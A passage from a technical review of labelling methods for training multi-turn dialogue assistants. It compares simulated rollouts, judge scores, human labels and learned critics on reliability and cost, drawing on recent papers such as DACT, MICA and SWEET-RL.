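Judges can improve as well. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without rollouts, known answers or human labels. They used the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step, and scored several solutions together. The trained model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error than the same language model judging each solution separately.

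### From solution steps to replies

Rollouts are noisy and depend on the continuing model in dialogue as they do in mathematics, but several of the remedies don't carry over. In mathematics, marking a step correct if any completion succeeds helps find steps from which success is nearly impossible. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that requiring more successes made their models worse on both tests. For the flight pair, the any-success rule would mark both replies correct more than 99.9% of the time, so it couldn't show which was better.

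The number of successful rollouts contains the information needed to form a preference pair, and it also helps show how far to trust a positive label. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives that steps marked correct from only a few successful rollouts have the noisiest labels.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also found that hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering. They argue that a fully correct step should be labelled 1, even if only some completions from it succeed. But a developer who wants to measure outcome value needs the success rate itself, and rounding 60% up to 1 discards it.

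Dividing by the success rate from scratch wouldn't help either. The equivalent in dialogue is the success rate from the prefix, which both branches share, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. If that rate were 50%, the cap would give both replies in the flight pair a score of 1, and they would tie.

Discounting repaired mistakes would change the flight pair more usefully. If conversations where the customer corrected a wrong booking counted as failures, A would have a 45% success rate and B 70%, so a label based on eight rollouts would favour B far more reliably. The label would also depend less on how readily simulated customers correct mistakes. But this rule would count a mistake that the customer can fix in seconds as a complete failure. Subtracting a smaller penalty for each correction would let the developer decide how much the inconvenience matters.

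Choosing the next step of an unfinished solution is closer to labelling a preference pair than either of the main tests is. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried this with their final 72-billion-parameter reward model, which scores correctness. At each step, another model wrote eight candidates and continued from the one with the highest score. The final answer was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% when a different reward model chose among eight finished solutions. They note that the step most likely to be correct may not be the one most likely to lead to the right answer, and suggest that models trained to predict success would suit this task better. They did not test their own rollout-trained model this way.

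## What does each kind of label cost, and how can they be combined?

A dialogue rollout needs two models, whereas a single model can finish a partly written solution in mathematics. Each of the two models has to read the conversation so far before it writes its next message, so outcome labels take far more compute than a judge's verdicts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to run fewer rollouts and to combine the ones they do run with scores for single turns.

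### Counting the tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most services charge by the token. The number of tokens that the models write during simulation is a product:

$$\text{pairs}\times 2\times\text{rollouts per branch}\times\text{remaining exchanges}\times\text{tokens per exchange}$$

Labelling 10,000 pairs by simulation takes 160,000 rollouts and 576 million tokens, assuming eight rollouts per branch, six remaining exchanges per rollout and 600 tokens per exchange. A judge that reads every pair in both orders needs 20,000 calls. If it writes 200 tokens of reasoning per call, it writes 4 million tokens in total, less than 1% of the number used in simulation.

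The assumed 600 tokens per exchange is reasonable. In Wu and colleagues' tests of CollabLLM, assistants wrote between 1,300 and 3,400 tokens per conversation. Their training conversations averaged about five exchanges, which suggests roughly 250 to 700 tokens per exchange for the assistant alone.

The models read many more tokens than they write. Suppose the prefix and the divergent turn total 1,000 tokens, and each exchange has a 100-token customer message and a 500-token reply. Over six exchanges, the two models make 12 calls and read 30,600 tokens, most of which they have read before. Over 160,000 rollouts, that comes to 4.9 billion tokens, more than eight times the number they write.

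Caching removes most of this work. A model can store its internal results for text it has processed and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. With a perfect cache, each model processes the opening once per branch and then only the other speaker's new messages, so the total falls to about 540 million tokens. Drawing a new customer goal for each rollout keeps the labels from favouring one booking, but if the goal comes first in the simulator's prompt, each rollout's prompt starts differently and the simulator can't reuse its stored results for the conversation. Putting the goal after the shared conversation avoids this.

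### Prices and wages

The prices here are invented round numbers, because real prices differ greatly between models and change often. Suppose a small model costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, a large model costs ten times as much, and reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal reading price. Small models play both speakers, and a large model is the judge.

| Method for labelling 10,000 pairs | Approximate cost |
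|---|---|
| A judge compares the two replies in both orders | $280 |
| Simulation, with a program checking the endings | $1,640 ($3,600 without caching) |
| Simulation, with a judge scoring the endings | $6,360 |
| One person reads each pair for two minutes | $2,500 to $7,000 |
| One person continues both branches of each pair | up to $150,000 |

In the third row, judging the endings costs more than simulating them because the large model has to read 160,000 conversations. Judging can also take a lot of computing time. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models for emotional support and had a judge score every reply. For their smaller models, scoring the conversations from one training step took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors with one judge, and about 50 minutes on 16 with another. If each step covered 16 scenarios, two passes through their 727 scenarios would take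 about 91 steps, or about 45 hours of judging with the faster judge.

The human costs are based on two rates of pay. Zhang, Bao and colleagues paid graduate students $7.50 an hour to check annotations for their study of clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues paid crowdworkers $10 for a conversation that took 28.4 minutes on average, or about $21 an hour. Those conversations had at least eight turns, so each turn cost at most $1.25. At that rate, six exchanges on each of two branches cost up to $15. Airline conversations would probably cost less, because changing a flight takes less time than writing a document, but that cost would still cover only one rollout per branch.

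Simulated labels cost less than human labels in this example, at about 16 cents a pair, but only because the simulation stops at eight rollouts per branch. A reliable label for the flight pair takes about 122 rollouts per branch, which would cost $2.50.

### Shorter and shared rollouts

Wu and colleagues used three rollouts per reply, each with at most two further exchanges. With those settings, the 10,000 pairs would take 72 million written tokens instead of 576 million. Their three training sets contained 1,500 conversations with 7,457 turns, so even two candidate replies per turn would have required about 45,000 rollouts. They also reused part of the simulation by continuing the training conversation with the next user message from one of the chosen reply's rollouts.

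Running fewer or shorter rollouts makes the labels less reliable. With three rollouts instead of eight, the share of wrong labels on the flight pair rises from 30% to 36%, excluding ties. Stopping after two exchanges reduces reliability more, because reply B needs three exchanges to change the flight.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues reduced the number of simulations by treating conversations as the same state if the assistant had drawn out the same pieces of missing information. A complete query in their data contained about six pieces. The assistant can draw out six pieces one at a time in 720 orders, but they form only 64 sets, so merging avoids much repeated work. Merging also assumes that nothing else about the conversation matters, but a user who has answered five clumsy questions may be about to give up, while another who supplied the same facts in two turns is content.

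### Judge scores throughout a tree

A judge can score every turn of a rollout instead of only the ending. DACT, a method from *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026), uses this approach to train a health coach in motivational interviewing, the counselling style that Baruch and colleagues also studied.

Each conversation has eight coach turns. At the fourth, the coach writes three alternative replies and a simulated client answers each in three ways, which gives nine branches. Each branch splits the same way at the sixth turn, giving 81 paths. Because the paths share their earlier turns, the models write 468 messages after the client's greeting, instead of the 1,296 that 81 separate conversations would need.

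GPT-5.4-mini scores each coach reply from 1 to 5 on three dimensions: encouraging the client's own reasons for change, responding safely to reluctance, and empathy. The program then works backwards from the ends of the tree. For dimension $d$ and message $n$, it computes

$$Q_d(n)=r_d(n)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|C(n)|}\sum_{n'\in C(n)}Q_d(n')$$

Here $r_d(n)$ is the judge's score for message $n$, which is zero for client messages. $C(n)$ is the set of messages that directly follow $n$. The discount $\gamma=0.5$ gives later scores less weight.

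Long and colleagues introduced this step for replies such as an open question, which may get a moderate score itself but lead to better turns afterwards. The discount limits how often those later turns can change a label. Suppose one reply scores 4 and the next two coach turns score 3 each, while a question scores 3 and the next two coach turns score 4 each. Halving the weight at every exchange gives the first reply a higher total (4 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 6.25) than the question (3 + 2 + 1 = 6). Without a discount, the question would have the higher total, 11 to 10. The formula as written also discounts at each client message, so the next coach turn would count for only a quarter. With either discount, the reply's own score has more than half of the total weight.

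DACT keeps a pair only when one reply is at least as good as the other on all three dimensions and better on at least one (Pareto dominance), which avoids having to weight the dimensions. Three trees per training round yielded 50 to 70 coach pairs out of a possible 90.

The rule gives only limited protection against noise. If two replies are equally good and the errors in their three scores are independent, one will beat the other on all three a quarter of the time. This will happen more often if the errors are positively correlated, as they probably are when one judge gives all three scores. The rule also discards pairs that involve a real trade-off, such as the flight pair if the dimensions were speed and success.

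After preference training, the coach averaged 4.24 out of 5 with four kinds of simulated client, up from 2.77 before. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.99 when its prompt contained the scoring rules. But Long and colleagues didn't train a version on the immediate scores alone, so we can't tell whether looking ahead improved the labels. The same judge also scored both the training data and the test.

Much of the gain came from another part of DACT, which trains the client, with the preferences reversed, to write messages that lead to worse coaching. Against one especially difficult client, the coach scored 4.25 when trained this way and 3.10 when the client stayed fixed during training. However, the trained client may be less realistic. When the researchers tested successive clients with the original coach, the share of turns dominated by difficult emotions rose from 13.5% to 82.5%. The scoring rules penalise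 many replies to an emotional client, so the client had probably learned what lowers the judge's scores. A label from a rollout with this client therefore measures how well a reply works with an unusually difficult person.

Long and colleagues also compared 80 of the labels with the choices of a trained practitioner, who agreed with 62 of them (77.5%). Agreement was 90% for pairs from the third training round, 65% for the ninth and 75% for the twelfth. The researchers suggest that agreement fell because both replies became competent as the coach improved. These pairs had the largest score gaps in each round, so agreement on typical pairs may be lower. The practitioner also saw only the client's profile, the conversation so far and the two replies, so a disagreement may reflect either a mistake by the judge or something in the later turns that the practitioner couldn't see.

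### Adding an immediate reward

Zhang, Bao and colleagues rewarded each clarifying question for what it obtained at once as well as for what followed:

$$R_{\text{turn}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_k-\lambda L_k\big)+\alpha\min(n,n_{\max})$$

The first part averages $K$ simulated paths. $F_k$ measures how completely and accurately the final answer covers the user's needs, $L_k$ is the length of the path, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each turn. The second part is a bonus for the $n$ new pieces of information the question draws out, up to a maximum.

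They removed each part in turn. One group of 250 test queries hid only the user's goal, and another hid details as well.

| Reward used in training | Answer coverage, goal hidden | Answer coverage, details hidden too | Facts per turn, goal hidden | Facts per turn, details hidden too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Immediate bonus only | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
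| Look-ahead only | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Removing the look-ahead part reduced the quality of the final answers more. Without it, the model still gathered facts quickly but apparently chose less useful ones. This is better evidence for looking ahead than DACT provides, because the rest of the method stayed the same. However, the immediate bonus came from a program that had access to the facts the user was hiding and counted how many came out, not from a judge's opinion.

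Any fact learned by asking the question already improves the final answer, so the sum counts that fact twice. If a judge's score replaces the bonus, double counting can reverse a correct outcome label. In the flight example, reply A has an immediate quality of 45 points and an outcome value of 60, while reply B has 0 and 70. If we add a share $w$ of the immediate quality to each outcome value, A gets $60+45w$ and B still gets 70. Any $w$ above about 0.22 makes A the chosen reply, even with perfect rollouts.

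Adding a small immediate reward can still help when rollouts are few and noisy. In many pairs, the reply that is better now also leads to a better outcome later, and a precise score for the current turn helps identify it. The best weight for the immediate reward therefore depends on how often it ranks the two replies differently from the later outcome.

MICA tested a range of weights. Its simulated user has emotional needs, and a judge estimates after each reply how far the user is from having them met. The immediate reward $r_t$ is the reduction in that distance at turn $t$. The return $R_t$ adds up this reward and all later ones, with each further turn counting 5% less. MICA combines the two as

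$$A_t=\alpha\,\frac{R_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Returns and immediate rewards are put on a common scale using their means and standard deviations. For returns, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are computed over four conversations at the same turn number. For immediate rewards, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are computed over all turns of those conversations. Only the immediate reward counts when $\alpha=0$, and only the return counts when $\alpha=1$.

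| Score on emotional-support test | Before training | Immediate rewards | Returns | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 38.5 | 36.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 50.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

The equal mix did best with both models. Each source alone produced most of the improvement, and neither was consistently better. The test used a different user simulator and judge from training, so these gains are less likely than DACT's to reflect one judge's biases.

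Zhang, Sun and colleagues then varied $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 with the second model, using five trials at each value. The model passed an average of 8.0 of the 30 test cases with immediate rewards alone, 9.0 with the equal mix and 8.4 with returns alone. These averages are too close to establish a best weight. The mix had a clearer advantage in consistency, with a standard deviation of 0.71 cases compared with 2.55 for immediate rewards alone. More weight on returns also lengthened conversations from about 27 turns to 32. Longer conversations may be appropriate for emotional support, but they would annoy someone changing a flight.

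The four conversations, unlike branches, share only their starting scenario, so by the eighth turn a higher return may be due to a calmer user rather than a better reply.

### The user's next message

Every rollout also contains some immediate evidence that costs nothing extra, namely the first thing the user writes after the reply. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, added this evidence to the final result when training agents for customer service. Their user simulator wrote each message together with a hidden label for its purpose. Confirming, finishing or supplying requested information counted as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing the goal counted as −1, and vague messages counted as 0. The training signal for a turn was

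$$A=A_{\text{outcome}}+0.5\,A_{\text{reaction}}$$

where both terms compare a conversation with others for the same task.

Adding user reactions to outcomes raised average success on nine sets of tasks from the τ-bench family from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The largest gains were in telecom support, which was not part of the reinforcement-learning data. On the original retail tasks, the smaller model's success fell from 52.2% to 43.8%. In a single follow-up run with the smaller model, the overall gain disappeared when the researchers assigned reactions to the wrong turn or randomised their signs, so it depended on what the user wrote.

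This signal has nearly the opposite bias from a judge that prefers complete-looking answers. In the flight example, reply B gets +1 whenever the customer names a booking. Reply A gets +1 after a right guess and −1 if the customer objects to a wrong one, so it averages about zero. The reaction supports the correct label here, but a needless question also gets +1 if the customer answers it patiently, as simulated customers tend to do. A developer could correct for this by subtracting a small penalty for each question.

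### Deciding which pairs to simulate

Running the same number of rollouts for every pair wastes computation on the clear ones. A program can instead simulate one conversation from each branch per round and stop when either branch leads by $k$ successes. For the flight pair, a round moves the lead towards B 28% of the time and towards A 18% of the time. The lead is then a random walk, and the chance that the wrong branch wins is

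$$\frac{1}{1+(0.28/0.18)^k}$$

With $k=7$ this is 4.3%. The program needs 64 rounds on average, about half the 122 rollouts per branch needed for similar reliability when the number of rollouts is fixed. A pair with success rates of 75% and 45% takes about 23 rounds.

The rule works badly when the branches are equally good. If both succeed 65% of the time, it takes 108 rounds on average to produce a meaningless label. The program therefore needs a maximum number of rounds, after which it records a tie. Even with that limit, the method mainly suits a developer who needs to trust individual labels.

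Another approach is to ask a judge first and simulate only when the judge's verdict is uncertain, for example when it changes with the order of the replies. If that happens for 30% of pairs, the cost of simulation falls by 70%. But in the flight pair, a judge biased towards complete-looking answers may pick reply A in both orders, and the program would then accept the wrong label without running a simulation. Like consensus filtering, this excludes the kind of pair for which rollouts are most useful.

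Simulating a random sample of the pairs the judge was confident about can reveal the problem. Suppose a developer checks 50 such pairs in which one reply asks a question, the other makes an assumption, and the judge chose the assumption. If they all resemble the flight pair, eight rollouts per branch will favour the question in about 28 pairs, favour the assumption in 12 and tie in 10. If the two kinds of reply were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The individual labels are still unreliable, but together they show which way the judge errs. This check takes 800 rollouts. The developer can then simulate every pair of that type, however confident the judge is. A sample drawn from all pairs might miss the bias, because most of them may not contain a question.

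### Replacing rollouts with a learned model

A model trained on the results of past conversations can also estimate the value of new replies without simulation. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SWEET-RL* for assistants that write code or design web pages with a simulated collaborator. In the coding task, the assistant gets a rough description of a function and can ask about the details for up to ten rounds. The final code succeeds only if it passes ten hidden tests.

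The researchers collected 15,000 coding conversations and 6,000 about web pages. They then trained a critic, a model that scores each assistant turn. The critic can read the reference solution $c$, which the assistant never sees. If $a_t$ is the assistant's turn and $o_t$ the conversation before it, the critic's score $A(o_t,a_t,c)$ estimates how much better that turn is than the assistant's average one. Training compares a better conversation (+) with a worse one (−) for the same task, and minimises a loss of the form

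$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t A(o_t^{+},a_t^{+},c)-\sum_t A(o_t^{-},a_t^{-},c)\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from DPO applied to whole conversations. One comparison doesn't show which turn made the difference, but over thousands of comparisons, the kinds of turns that appear mostly in successful conversations should get higher scores. The critic then gives the assistant a reward for each turn. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points in success and win rates over other multi-turn training methods.

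Using a critic saves more tokens as the number of pairs grows. At 600 tokens per exchange, 15,000 conversations of ten rounds take at most 90 million tokens. Eight rollouts per branch use 57,600 tokens for each pair, so simulation would use the same amount on about 1,600 pairs. Beyond that, each new pair requires two readings by the critic, although training the critic also takes compute.

A critic that can see the solution can recognise a useful question, because it can compare what the assistant asked with what the assistant still needs to know, which an ordinary judge has to guess. But like a simulator with a fixed goal, a critic that knows the solution may rank reply A above reply B whenever A happens to guess the right booking. Averaging the critic's scores over several plausible goals would correct this.

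A critic also learns from many conversations, which reduces the effect of luck in any single rollout, but it inherits the simulator's bias and becomes outdated as the assistant improves.
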